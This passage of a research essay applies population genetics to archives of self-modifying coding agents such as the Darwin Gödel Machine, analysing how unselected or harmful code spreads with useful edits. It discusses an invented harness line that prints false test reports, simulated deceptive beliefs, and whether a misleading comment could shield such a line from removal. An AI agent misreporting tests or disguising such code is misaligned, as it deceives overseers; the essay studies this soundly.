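Kimura's formula assumes a well-mixed population of constant size, in which any member can compete with any other. It also assumes that only two types exist, that no further mutations occur until one of them has won, and that the advantage is small and constant. Hardly any of these assumptions hold for an archive. The DGM never deletes an agent, its runs are short, and new edits arrive long before the old ones have spread. The 3% is also an advantage in number of children, not in benchmark points. The table therefore shows roughly how much attachment to a driver can matter, but it doesn't predict the outcome of any particular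 run.

The figure of 0.13 applies when the driver and the harmful trait start in the same agent, as they do if one edit contains both. If the harmful trait comes first, it has to survive until a driver appears in one of its carriers. Barton (1994), in *The reduction in fixation probability caused by substitutions at linked loci*, offers a simple way to think about this. Without recombination, the next successful driver takes the trait to fixation if it arises in a carrier and eliminates the trait if it arises anywhere else. The trait's chance of fixation is therefore its expected share of the population when that driver arises.

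Barton applied this reasoning to mildly helpful variants. If sweeps begin at a rate of λ per generation and are frequent compared with the variant's advantage s, its chance of fixation is about (1/N) × λ/(λ − s). For a harmful trait with disadvantage d, the formula becomes (1/N) × λ/(λ + d). With 100 agents, a 3% disadvantage and one sweep every 20 generations, the chance of fixation is about 0.006, roughly 40 times what it would be without drivers. The true figure is a little lower because a driver that arises in an agent with the harmful trait starts at a slight disadvantage.

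Good and Desai (2014) give a more general rule in *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations*. Selection needs about 1/d generations to remove a trait that reduces fitness by a fraction d, or about 33 generations for a 3% reduction. If the population's next common ancestor emerges much sooner than that, the trait does about as well as a neutral one. Harmful mutations accumulate more in the largest and fastest-adapting populations, even though these populations are better at finding beneficial ones. Selection would similarly have little time to remove a slightly harmful trait from an archive in which a new best agent appears every few rounds.

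A passenger's effect also depends on when it arrives. According to *A tug-of-war between driver and passenger mutations in cancer* (2014), harmful passengers already in a cell when a driver arises reduce the driver's chance of taking over the tumour. Those that arise while the driver is spreading mainly reduce how much the tumour gains. In an archive, a harmful line in the same edit as the driver lowers the child's first score, which reduces its early chances of becoming a parent. A harmful line that a descendant adds later, when many agents already carry the driver, can do little to stop the driver.

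### Draft, interference, background selection and the ratchet

Geneticists have names for several other consequences of linkage, and each of them has a counterpart in an archive.

Genetic draft is John Gillespie's term for the randomness that hitchhiking adds to the fate of linked variants. It comes from chance in which individuals get beneficial mutations, whereas drift comes from chance in how many offspring individuals have. A larger population averages out drift but also produces more beneficial mutations, so draft remains. Maynard Smith and Haigh estimated that if a population grew from 10,000 to 100 million, the half-life of neutral variation would increase 10,000-fold under drift alone but only about fourfold with hitchhiking. Adding agents to an archive may likewise do little to make the fate of unselected traits predictable if a few beneficial changes still determine which agents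 become parents. A trait that became more common in one round because it was linked to a beneficial change will probably do so again in the next, since its carriers still have that change. A steady rise over many rounds is therefore poor evidence that the trait itself is under selection.

Hill-Robertson interference, named after William Hill and Alan Robertson, is the tendency of selection on one mutation to weaken selection on others linked to it. In asexual populations it often takes the form of clonal interference, which *Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* (2008) describes as competition between beneficial mutations in different individuals. Since the mutations can't be combined, the one with the larger benefit usually drives out the other. In a population of 1,000, a new variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of fixation when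 nothing else is happening. With a strong sweep every 20 generations, Barton's formula gives a chance of about 0.13%, hardly better than the 0.1% of a neutral variant. An edit that made an agent's reports accurate and slightly raised its score could easily disappear in this way because a much better editing tool appeared in another lineage.

Background selection, the counterpart of hitchhiking, is the loss of harmless or useful variants because they are linked to harmful ones. In *Effect of background selection against deleterious mutations on weakly selected linked variants* (1994), Charlesworth explains that this acts much like shrinking the population, so that selection acts less reliably on small benefits and harms. The DGM provides a drastic example because it discards broken children. If one of those children had also contained a good safeguard against false reports, the safeguard would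 have been lost too, unless the proposer wrote it again elsewhere.

Muller's ratchet, which the geneticist Hermann Muller described in 1964, is the gradual build-up of harmful mutations in a population without recombination. If the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations all happen to leave no descendants, the population can't easily recreate their genomes, because two damaged genomes can't exchange parts. The minimum amount of damage in the population then rises by one step. Good and Desai note that harmful mutations can in extreme cases cause fitness to decline. In an archive of agents, each step would be a small defect now present in every agent still producing children. Systems that keep only a few agents, such as Darzi and colleagues' method, which keeps the best four, seem more exposed than the DGM, which also stores their ancestors. Going back to an ancestor, however, loses all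 the later improvements. An agent's code is easier to repair than a genome, since the proposer can delete a bad line if something prompts it to look for one.

### Hitchhiking in forty yeast populations

Passengers were common in an experiment with baker's yeast. In *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013) sequenced 40 of about 600 populations that had grown in a rich medium for 1,000 generations. Of the 40, 14 had a million cells and 26 had 100,000. The researchers took samples at 12 points, about 80 generations apart, to follow each mutation over time. Their method detected mutations that reached at least about 10% of a population. They found 1,020 of these, and 253 became fixed.

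The mutations usually spread in groups, which Lang and colleagues call cohorts, and those in a cohort often had no functional connection. Several cohorts often competed at once. In one population, a cohort with two probable drivers was overtaking an older lineage when the older lineage gained a probable driver of its own. After gaining another, the older lineage took over the whole population, and the rival cohort died out despite its useful mutations.

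To find the drivers, Lang and colleagues looked for genes with mutations in several populations. If mutations had fallen at random on yeast's 5,799 genes, about two genes would have had three or more. They found 24 such genes, which accounted for 14% of the mutations. In these genes, 37% of protein-changing mutations became fixed, compared with 23% of protein-changing mutations in other genes. Some of the remaining mutations are probably drivers that occurred only once or twice, rather than passengers.

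The experiment also tested the central idea of hitchhiking directly. Lang and colleagues measured how quickly each mutation initially spread, which reflects the combined effect of the mutation and everything else in the cell. Among mutations that initially spread at the same rate, the type of mutation did not affect the chance of fixation, so a neutral mutation in a very fit cell did as well as a strongly beneficial one in a less fit cell.

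Lang and colleagues identified a passenger mutation in one population by separating it from the mutations it had spread with. By generation 545, two mutations had become fixed, in the genes ELO1 and GAS1, and a third, in STE12, was close to fixation. The evolved cells had a 4.3% advantage over their ancestor. The researchers crossed three of the evolved clones with the ancestor, which reshuffled the mutations, and measured the fitness of 80 offspring. Those with the GAS1 or STE12 mutation did better, but the ELO1 mutation had no effect, which showed that it had become fixed as a neutral hitchhiker.

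These frequencies don't apply to yeast in general, let alone to agents. Lang and colleagues chose the 40 populations because a marked lineage had risen above 10% in them in an earlier study, so the sample may favour populations with large sweeps. They also found that a mutation with a given initial rate was less likely to become fixed in the larger populations, where more competitors could interfere with it.

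Treating repeated mutations as evidence of selection would also be misleading for an archive. When the same yeast gene mutates in many separate populations, selection is a good explanation, because mutations otherwise fall more or less at random. A language model tends to propose some edits repeatedly, so the same edit could appear in many runs without raising a score. The crosses are a better method to follow, because they measured each mutation's effect without the others. In *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*, Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016) make the same general point that finding a mutation in an evolved lineage does not prove it was beneficial. They deleted or amplified almost every yeast gene separately, measured the effects under three conditions, and found that most of the changes were neutral or harmful.

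### Hitchhiking in strings of bits

The evidence from genetic algorithms is closer to software, and it shows that passengers can slow the search itself. The test problem that rewards complete blocks of ones, on which useless zeros hitchhiked, is one of the Royal Road functions. Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and John Holland designed these functions to be easy for genetic algorithms, which can recombine blocks from different strings. *Potholes on the Royal Road* (Belding, 2001) bases its own test problem on a version that uses strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. In that version, each complete block earns points, and certain combinations of neighbouring blocks earn more.

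Belding recounts that the genetic algorithm did worse on these problems than the random-mutation hillclimber, a very simple program that flips a random bit in a single string and keeps the change unless the score falls. Forrest and Mitchell identified hitchhiking as a major reason for the genetic algorithm's poor result.

A random block of eight bits has a 1 in 256 chance of being all 1s. The first string to complete a block has 0s in about 28 of its other 56 positions, and these don't affect the score while their blocks are incomplete. When copies of this string take over the population, its 0s replace the 1s that other strings had in those positions. The hillclimber can't lose 1s this way because it has no population.

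Recombination did not prevent this, because it rarely separates bits that are close together. Belding's genetic algorithm recombined 70% of the pairs of parents, cutting both strings at one random point. The cut falls between a block and the bit next to it in about 1% of matings, and between a block and a bit 30 places away in about 33%. Zeros close to the completed block are therefore the most likely to spread with it, as the 1974 model would predict.

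Mitchell and colleagues reduced hitchhiking by designing another Royal Road function in which each new level of completed blocks raised the score by less. This result also fits the model. A smaller advantage increases c/s, and the slower sweep gives recombination more time to separate the passengers from the driver. The same change would not help in an archive that copies whole agents, because c is zero and c/s therefore stays at zero. A weaker driver would still spread with all its passengers, only more slowly.

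The zeros became a problem only after they had spread. Something similar could happen with an odd log format that an agent inherits along with a good editing tool. The format may cause no problems until another tool has to read the logs, and by then every good agent may have it.

### Deceptive beliefs in simulated models

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) applies these ideas to a simulated population of AI models. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. Its alignment signal measures how good it makes the model look on a test, and its value measures how good or bad its real effects are. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. A model's fitness is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate, and fitter models are more likely to become parents.

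In the relevant version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had an average signal of 0.7 and an average value of 0.7. Neutral ones had 0.2 and 0.1, and deceptive ones had 0.7 and −0.7. Children copied all their parent's beliefs exactly. Deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% at the end, averaged over 50 runs, when their cluster supplied 10% of the initial pool, and 55.3% when it supplied 50%.

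The rise from 10% to 31.8% exaggerates the change because the two percentages measure different things. The 10% covers only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% covers every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including some from the neutral cluster. For instance, if the neutral beliefs' signals and values were uncorrelated and each had a standard deviation of 0.3, more than a quarter of those beliefs would count as deceptive before any selection.

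A simpler version of the simulation, which drew all beliefs from one bell-shaped distribution, permits a fairer comparison. With no correlation between signal and value, a quarter of beliefs should be deceptive at the start, and 34.7% were deceptive at the end. With a perfect correlation, none were. One would expect this if the test removes beliefs with a negative signal and does not detect value. If it removed all such beliefs, half of those remaining in the uncorrelated case would be deceptive.

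Most of the effect is therefore direct selection. Eicher gave the deceptive cluster a high signal, which the simulation rewards. A deceptive belief raises its model's score without being linked to another belief, so it is a driver with a harmful side effect. Eicher's results with better tests support this reading. In a later version, making the signal track value more closely over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. Combining this with mutation and with a test that adapted to common deceptive beliefs reduced it by 8.7 points.

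Real passengers in this simulation would be low-signal beliefs that spread because their models also had high-signal beliefs. They could occur, since children copy whole models. Eicher argues that linkage allows low-signal beliefs to "piggy back" on others, but bases this on a version that added mutation and a rule by which similar beliefs respond to similar test questions. Under strong selection, the average test score was 0.70 with neither addition, 0.71 with the rule alone, 0.96 with mutation alone and 0.99 with both.

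Those scores show that the similarity rule adds a little to what mutation achieves, but not that low-signal beliefs became more common. The rule also changes which beliefs the test detects together, whereas linkage in the genetic sense concerns which beliefs children inherit together. One could isolate the effect of linkage by running the simulation twice, once with whole copying and once with beliefs reshuffled among the models in every generation, and comparing how many low-signal beliefs survive.

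## How the rule for choosing parents spreads passengers

The results from population genetics take an agent's fitness as given. In an archive, the rule for choosing parents turns scores into numbers of children, so it also determines how fast a driver's passengers spread. Under the DGM's rule, each working child an agent has makes it less likely to be chosen as a parent again. This seems to prevent any one agent from taking over, but it doesn't restrain the agent's family as a whole.

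### The DGM's formula

Zhang and colleagues give each agent in the archive a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

The score lies between 0 and 1. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 for very poor agents, 0.5 for an agent that solves half its tasks, and close to 1 for very good ones. The second factor halves the weight after the first working child and cuts it to a third after the second. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In the SWE-bench run, the program drew two parents at a time and could draw the same agent twice. It left out agents with a perfect score.

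An extra percentage point raises an agent's weight by about 10% when its score is near 20%, by 5% near 50%, and by only 0.5% near 80%. A passenger that lowers its carriers' scores by three points therefore reduces their weight by 25% at a score of 20%, but by less than 2% at 80%. Scores in the original SWE-bench run stayed at or below 50%, where they strongly affect weight. In Ren and colleagues' rerun, scores rose from 60.0% to 86.7%. If the rerun kept the original constants, the best agent's weight was only a third higher than the seed's, before adjusting for the number of children, and selection against slightly harmful passengers would have been weak.

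Broken children don't count in the second factor, so an agent whose edits usually fail keeps its weight. The program keeps drawing it, but it adds few agents to the archive. A trait that makes an agent worse at editing code can therefore lower its fitness without changing its benchmark score. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the DGM's public logs and found that differences in editing success can be large. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when the agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the seed agent did all the editing.

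### One strong agent and its family

Suppose an archive holds ten agents that score 20% and one unrelated agent that scores 50%, and none of them has children yet. Each weak agent has a weight of 0.047 and the strong one has 0.5, so the strong agent has a 51% chance of being the next parent. The strong agent then has four working children, one after another, which also score 50%.

| Founder's working children | Founder's weight | Chance that the founder is the next parent | Chance that the next parent is from its clade |
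|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.167 | 10% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 6% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 4% | 82% |

The founder's own chance of being chosen as a parent falls to 4%, but each of its four children starts with the full weight of 0.5, so the chance of choosing someone from the clade (the founder and its children) rises to 82%. If the founder's code contained a stray line as well as a better editing tool, all four children inherited the line, and the next parent now has an 82% chance of carrying it.

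This doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. When an agent with n working children produces another as good as itself, its clade gains the child's full weight, while the parent loses only 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) of that amount, which is half for a first child and a sixth for a second. A clade loses weight only if the new child is much worse than its parent. For a founder that scores 50%, a first child would have to score below 39%, and a second below 26%.

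Real children keep only part of their parent's lead. In the logs of the SWE-bench run, Rong He found that a ten-point difference between parents corresponded to a difference of about 6.5 points between their children. If the four children in the example kept 65% of the founder's lead, they would score 39.5%, and the clade's chance would be 71% instead of 82%.

Other systems use similar rules. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that write computer-checked proofs. Its rule also divides an agent's score by one plus its number of children, but the score is adjusted for task difficulty and isn't passed through a sigmoid. With the same eleven agents and equally difficult tasks, the strong agent would start with a 20% chance of being chosen as the parent, and the chance of choosing a parent from its clade would reach 51% after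 four children. The clade still takes over, but more slowly, because the score has less effect on which parent is chosen.

### Measuring spread when nothing is deleted

Because the DGM never deletes a stored agent, a trait that first appears after the seed agent can neither reach 100% of the archive nor disappear from it. The fixation probabilities for neutral and harmful traits therefore have no exact counterpart here. Three other measures are more useful:

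- **Share of parent probability:** the sum of the carriers' chances of becoming the next parent.
- **Share of new agents:** the proportion of carriers among, for example, the last ten agents added to the archive.
- **Presence in the final agent:** whether the agent that the run returns has the trait.

In the example, after the founder has had four children, 5 of the 15 stored agents (33%) carry the stray line, but the chance that the next parent chosen carries it is 82%. The four newest agents all carry it.

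Conversely, a trait may have most of the parent probability for much of a run and still be missing from the final agent, because the best agent came from a smaller clade or from a branch that had dropped the trait. The final agent's own code matters to someone who deploys only that agent, while the parent probability matters more to someone who plans to continue the run.

The closest thing to a sweep in the DGM's SWE-bench run is the clade of agent 24, which gained the text-replacement tool. Zhang and colleagues drew a family tree dominated by agent 24's descendants, which suggests a sweep, but they did not report the clade's share of parent probability or of new agents, which would measure it.

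Agent 24's code also contained changes from its ancestors. An earlier edit had let agents view part of a file instead of all of it, and had added a 54-line test file for this feature. Agent 24's descendants could inherit the test file too, although it was older than the new tool and unrelated to it. A successful edit can thus spread passengers that several earlier agents collected, as well as those that arrived with it.

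### How a lucky agent founds a clade

Every DGM run starts from one seed agent and lasts only a few generations, so the first few agents to have children strongly influence what the rest inherit. Luck in their scores can decide which agents these are. If an agent solves each of n tasks with probability p, its measured score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an agent with a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points on 10 tasks, 5.2 on 60 and 2.8 on 200. Two siblings with that true rate might be tested on 60 tasks, with one scoring a standard error too high and the other a standard error too low. They would appear to solve 25% and 15%, and the DGM's rule would make the higher scorer about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent. If only the higher scorer has a stray line, the line gets the same advantage.

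This calculation exaggerates the effect of luck because it treats all tasks as equally hard. An agent solves some tasks every time and others never, so its score varies less between repeated tests than the formula predicts. Rong He estimates from the run without an archive that chance in testing accounts for at most about 3.3 points of the typical difference between parent and child, which corresponds to about 2.3 points for a single score. With this smaller error, the lucky sibling is about 1.5 times as likely to become a parent.

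The DGM does not retest an agent to check a lucky score. The agent's children are scored separately, so they do not inherit its luck, but they do enlarge its clade. Suppose ten agents are equally good and one of them has the stray line. Its clade has a 10% chance of supplying the next parent. After one child as good as its parent, the chance is 14%, and after a second such child of the same founder it is 21%, if the other nine agents still have no children. Each success makes the next more likely, so luck early in a run has lasting effects. Biologists call it a founder effect when the accidental traits of a few founders become common in a new population. The line spreads here by drift rather than hitchhiking, because its carriers had no real advantage.

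The DGM's staged testing corrects lucky scores more often than unlucky ones. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, an agent takes 50 further tests only if it solves more than 40% of the first ten. An agent with a true success rate of 50% has a 38% chance of missing this threshold and keeping its low score. This can prevent a useful edit, along with any passengers, from founding a clade.

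Chance may also affect the edits more than their purpose suggests. Each ordinary DGM edit starts from one failed task, chosen at random. If the diagnosis helped with that task in particular, the child should solve it more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Rong He found that 12 of 145 such edits fixed the chosen task, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice made no difference. The diagnoses may still have been useful, since a general improvement could help with all tasks equally. But the average edit in the SWE-bench run raised the score by only 1.1 points, and individual changes varied widely.

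In the same paper's simulations, the DGM's rule chooses the parents, and edits have no effect on average, though individual edits help or harm. The best score was typically 51%, compared with 50.0% in the real run. The

 simulations used the size of the variation from that run, so the agreement shows only that choosing among varied edits could be enough to produce the gains. If this choosing is the main cause, progress depends on a few agents whose edits happened to work, and these agents also pass on the rest of their code.

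### Always choosing the best agent

A simpler rule always picks the agent with the highest score. That agent is then the only parent, so only its passengers spread until another agent beats its score. If the new best agent is a descendant, it usually has the same passengers and some of its own. If it comes from another clade, the old passengers stop spreading at once.

Zhang and colleagues tested this rule in a version called DGM Greedy. It scored 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the normal DGM, and 30.0% on Polyglot, compared with 38.0%. The SWE-bench result is weak evidence because each figure comes from one run. In Rong He's simulations, the normal rule's best score fell between 37% and 65% in nine runs out of ten, so 39.7% could be an unlucky run of the normal DGM. The Polyglot result is more convincing, because three runs of the normal DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation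 of 2.3 points, and the greedy version's 30.0% is well below their range. None of these runs tracked passengers, so the effect on them is inferred from the rule rather than measured.

A lucky score also has more effect under the greedy rule. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better. The highest score among 16 equally good candidates exceeds the true value by 1.77 standard errors on average. For agents with a true success rate of 20%, tested on 60 equally hard tasks, that is about nine percentage points. The greedy rule would choose the top-scoring agent as the parent of every child until another agent beat its inflated score. The DGM's rule would choose it in about 13% of the next draws, roughly twice its fair share.

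In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final selection score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In loops that began with an already good instruction and used 16 questions, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on unseen questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Useless or slightly harmful edits can therefore enter a lineage by luck, without a driver. Hu and Tang suspect that a lucky winner then keeps out better candidates, which they call lock-in, but their experiments do not isolate this effect. They also studied instructions, not archives of agents.

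### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges a potential parent by its whole clade. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that a good coder is not always a good ancestor. They add up all the tests that an agent and its descendants have passed and failed:

clade success rate = passed tests / (passed tests + failed tests).

The program then draws a random number for each agent from a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that centres close to the clade's success rate and narrows as tests accumulate. The agent with the highest number becomes the parent. Towards the end of the run, the program makes the curves narrower, so differences between agents count for more. It does not penalise agents for having many children.

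For the same eleven agents, the rules give these chances that the next parent comes from the strong agent's clade. All the figures are calculated, and those for the HGM apply to the start of a run.

| Rule | Before the founder has children | After four equally good children |
|---|---|---|
| Score divided by one plus children, no sigmoid | 20% | 51% |
| DGM | 51% | 82% |
| HGM, 10 tests per agent | 61% | 94% |
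| HGM, 60 tests per agent | over 99% | over 99% |
| Always the best agent | 100% | 100% |

With enough tests, the HGM concentrates reproduction in a strong clade almost as much as the greedy rule does, and neutral passengers in that clade spread just as quickly. However, the HGM also counts an agent's successes towards its ancestors, including those that lived before a passenger appeared, and this works against passengers. Suppose the strong agent's parent scored 20%, and each agent took 60 tests. After the four grandchildren, the parent's clade success rate is 45%. The program is then much more likely to return to the parent than it was at 20%, and the parent's new children would lack both the driver and any passenger that arrived with the strong agent.

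If a passenger trait makes later edits worse, the descendants' failures lower the clade's success rate, even if the first agent with the trait scored well. The published algorithm adds every child to the tree, so a broken child also counts against its ancestors once it fails tests. Likewise, if an edit helps an agent write better children, their successes count in the agent's favour.

Luck can also affect which agents the HGM chooses as parents. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks and then do worse as testing continued. They attribute this mostly to easy tasks finishing sooner when many tests run at once, and report that the effect had almost gone after 50 tests. Until then, an agent can become a parent because of an inflated record. Darzi and colleagues also show that the random number for an untested agent averages 1/2, whatever its edit contains. If the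 program lets agents reproduce before their first test, this would favour new agents in an archive where most agents solve 20% of tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested whether clades predict future success by comparing each agent's estimate with the best score among its descendants, leaving out the branch that contained the best descendant. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the HGM's estimate and 0.29 for the DGM's when estimates based on more tests were given more weight. Without this weighting, the correlations were much closer, at 0.51 and 0.41. The HGM's final agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks, and the DGM's solved 32.

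A repeated comparison by Darzi and colleagues also favours the HGM's way of choosing parents. Over twelve runs in each of four settings, it scored 0.9 to 3.6 points higher than choosing parents by their own scores. However, the comparison was uneven, because the HGM's method tested at least 144 children per run, while the other tested only 24 after using most of its budget on preparation.

The HGM's agents produced one possible passenger. Wang and colleagues report that many agents saved a record of their code changes in a file, usually under the same name. Each time a descendant changed the file, the record of that change contained the earlier record, until the files were hard for a person to read. The researchers suggest that such files might help agents plan further ahead, but they did not test whether the files affected scores or the number of children. Since many agents wrote them, biased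 mutation could also explain why the files were common.

### Letting a language model choose

In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, the language model picks the version to build on, based on earlier rewards, the search history and recorded lessons. It may keep several different versions instead of only the best, and it can also rewrite its strategy for choosing. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues report preliminary tests in which the system could improve its own rule for choosing parents.

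Such systems make it harder to say which behaviours are unselected. With a fixed formula, a behaviour that changes neither the score nor the number of working children cannot affect an agent's chance of becoming a parent. But a language model's choice of parent may depend on anything it reads. If it read the false test reports from the invented example and favoured the agent because of them, the line that prints them would be a driver, even though the benchmark score stayed the same.

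## How rewriting and merging keep, lose or pass on passengers

A child in an archive starts as a full copy of its parent, but the language model that then edits it may delete or garble a passenger unrelated to the edit's purpose. Some systems also let an agent borrow from agents outside its own lineage. A passenger can then be separated from its driver, or appear in agents whose ancestors never had it.

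### A secret order inside a useful table

The closest measurement of how well passengers survive comes from research on plagiarism. Companies' harnesses sometimes leak, and a plagiarist could run a leaked harness through a self-improvement program and sell the result as new. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, asked whether a hidden mark in the original would still identify the copy. The mark is like any other passenger because the proposer has no information about it and no reason to keep or remove it.

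Their agents played ALFWorld, a set of text games about finding household objects and putting them somewhere. The harness consisted of a prompt and a file with two tools, one for finding objects and one for placing them. The file also held a table listing where each of 61 types of object was most likely to be, estimated from 3,493 earlier games. The finding tool searched in the table's order. Agents succeeded in 88.2% of games with the table and 83.6% with a default search order, so the table raised the success rate by 4.6 percentage points.

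Many of its entries were nearly tied. Apples, for instance, turned up in 41% of visits to a fridge, 34% to a dining table and 31% to a side table. A secret key set the order within each group of near-ties, so one owner's agents would try the side table first and another's the fridge. Over 1,000 games and 20 different keys, the secret order changed the success rate by −0.4 points compared with ordering by frequency (interval −1.5 to +0.7).

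The order of the tied entries is therefore a passenger, and the table is its driver. Pleiotropy doesn't explain the order, because shuffling the ties loses none of the table's benefit. Biased mutation doesn't explain it either, because although a language model might well write its own table of where apples are, it would be unlikely to choose the same secret order across dozens of rows. Programs that had never contained the table matched a key in only 1 of 1,400 tests. The case differs from a textbook one only in that the order was already in the seed agent, so the experiment shows whether a passenger stays in a lineage with its driver, but doesn't show one spreading from a single agent to many.

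Li and colleagues used three published evolution programs, HarnessX, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve. HarnessX never changed the file with the table. From the other two, they took the 76 final agents whose lineages included at least one accepted rewrite of that file, and had each play 134 new games. They then compared each agent's search order with the secret key and with 199 other keys. The secret key still showed in 62 of the 76 agents, including 34 of the 36 with one such rewrite in their lineage and 28 of the 40 with two or more.

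### The chance of losing a passenger

Li and colleagues break the loss of a piece of content into three steps:

h = r × d × A.

Here h is the chance that one proposed edit makes the lineage lose the content, r is the chance that the edit touches the part of the harness containing the content, d is the chance that such an edit drops it, and A is the chance that the system accepts the result. In the Price equation, d belongs to the changes made during copying and A to selection.

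With Alibaba's model Qwen3.6 as the proposer, GEPA produced 318 rewrites of a tool file whose table was still intact. Of these, 49 deleted the table, changed it or broke the file, so d was 15.4%. GEPA accepted 8 of the 49, so A was 16.3%, and the loss per rewrite of the file, d × A, was 2.5%. If GEPA had worked on the tool file in only half of its edits, r would be 0.5 and h about 1.3%. Selection did not favour rewrites that kept the table, since GEPA accepted only 12% of them (32 of 269). Losses were rare mainly because GEPA rejected most edits of any kind.

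The loss rate per accepted edit matters more for the agent at the end of a lineage. In later runs with the same proposer, 7.4% of accepted edits to the file erased the secret order. If that rate stayed constant, half of all lineages would lose the order within about nine accepted edits.

Li and colleagues recorded the formula's predictions before 96 further runs. For Qwen3.6, the version that included selection was somewhat better than the version without it at predicting which lineages would keep their content. It did not clearly beat the assumption that every lineage had the same chance of doing so, although that chance was calculated from the results themselves. The loss rates measured in preliminary tests were also inaccurate, as Qwen3.6 lost content less often in the real runs and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna lost it more often. The formula seems more useful for finding the step at which a passenger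 disappears than for predicting what will happen to any one lineage.

### Five proposers and their habits

Of the three factors, d varied most. To measure d on its own, Li and colleagues turned selection off, gave five models the same files and feedback, and counted how many pairs of tied entries were still in the secret order after one rewrite.

| Proposer | What it typically did to the table | Order kept per rewrite | Final GEPA agents that still showed the key |
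|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Copied it almost word for word | 0.999 | 7 of 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Changed about 6 of the 61 rows, mostly by copying errors | 0.983 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.6 | Kept it whole or deleted it | 0.93 | 34 of 35 |
| gpt-6-luna | Dropped many rows and kept the rest in order | 0.59 | 6 of 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Wrote out few or no rows, with a note that the rest was unchanged | 0.002 | 0 of 6 |

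The result in the last row is due as much to GEPA as to the model. GEPA replaces the old file with whatever the model sends back, so if the model sends a note saying that the rest is unchanged, the note becomes part of the new file and the table is lost. ShinkaEvolve can instead ask for changes to particular lines. With that format, gpt-oss-120b kept 96% of the order. Qwen3.6 lost or changed the table in 0.7% of ShinkaEvolve's line-by-line patches, compared with 45.8% of its whole-file rewrites.

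This may apply to the DGM, although Li and colleagues did not test it or any other system whose agents edit files through tools. The DGM's seed agent had to overwrite entire files, so the model could drop something with every edit. If the pattern carries over, passengers became less likely to be lost once node 24 had its text-replacement tool, because the model could then edit one function without reproducing everything around it.

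How a table was written also affected whether it survived rewriting intact. Li and colleagues wrote the same table in two ways, once with the furniture names and once with numbers pointing to a list of names. Qwen3.6 lost or changed the named version in 16.1% of rewrites and the numbered one in 52.5%. When it deleted a table, it described the table as "hard-coded" or "static" in the reasons it gave in 60% to 83% of cases.

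An accurate note above the numbered table on where its numbers came from reduced the losses from 52.5% to 23.3%, and an instruction there to leave the table alone reduced them to 11.4%. A comment of the same length on another subject had no detectable effect, so the reductions came from the comments' content. For gpt-6-luna, the note on origins had no effect and the instruction was partly effective.

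Code that looks responsible also survives rewrites. In another test, the tool file contained a check that ran on every command but never had to intervene. Qwen3.6 kept it in 88% of rewrites and gpt-6-luna in 91%, while gpt-oss-120b kept it in 98%, even while discarding the table.

A harness line that reports passing tests might therefore last longer if a comment above it describes it as a standard reporting step. Li and colleagues tested only a truthful explanation, so it is still unknown whether a false one protects as well. The proposer's instructions can outweigh all of this. When the researchers asked Qwen3.6 for more general code, or for code without hard-coded data, it lost the table in 75% to 100% of rewrites. This removed the secret order but also lost the 4.6 points.

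### What selection notices

By default, GEPA accepts an edit if the child wins more of three games than its parent did. Three games give little information about an edit's effect. By Li and colleagues' calculation, an edit that drops a table worth 4.6 points should still be accepted 87% as often as a harmless one. Across several kinds of marked content, accepted edits contained 29 losses, close to the 30.2 expected from the proposers' habits alone. Even a broken tool file, which lowered the score by 12.7 points, was accepted in 4 of 9 cases, about the same rate as an intact one.

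With ten games per decision, GEPA accepted none of 12 broken files and only 1 of 20 edits that lost the table. But it also accepted only 2 of 19 edits that lost a second table, which had no measurable value, compared with 27 of 65 edits that kept it. This happened because content often disappeared when the whole file broke, and selection rejected the broken file. This is background selection, in which a neutral change (the deletion) is rejected because it is linked to a harmful one (the broken file). A worthless passenger can therefore gain some protection from being in a file that the agent needs. The counts are small, and the result for broken files is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the paper.

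Even at 30 games per decision, some accepted edits lost the useful table. The final choice among all candidates, based on 40 further games, did more to preserve it. In the 30-game runs, 31 of the 150 candidates with rewritten files had lost the table, but no edit in the chosen agents' lineages had removed it. Li and colleagues also recalculated the final choice in the earlier runs with fewer games. Going from five games to 40 raised the share of chosen agents with the useful table from 95% to 100%, while the share with the worthless one fell from 92% to 88%. More games helped preserve the useful table and the secret order inside it, but not content without a driver.

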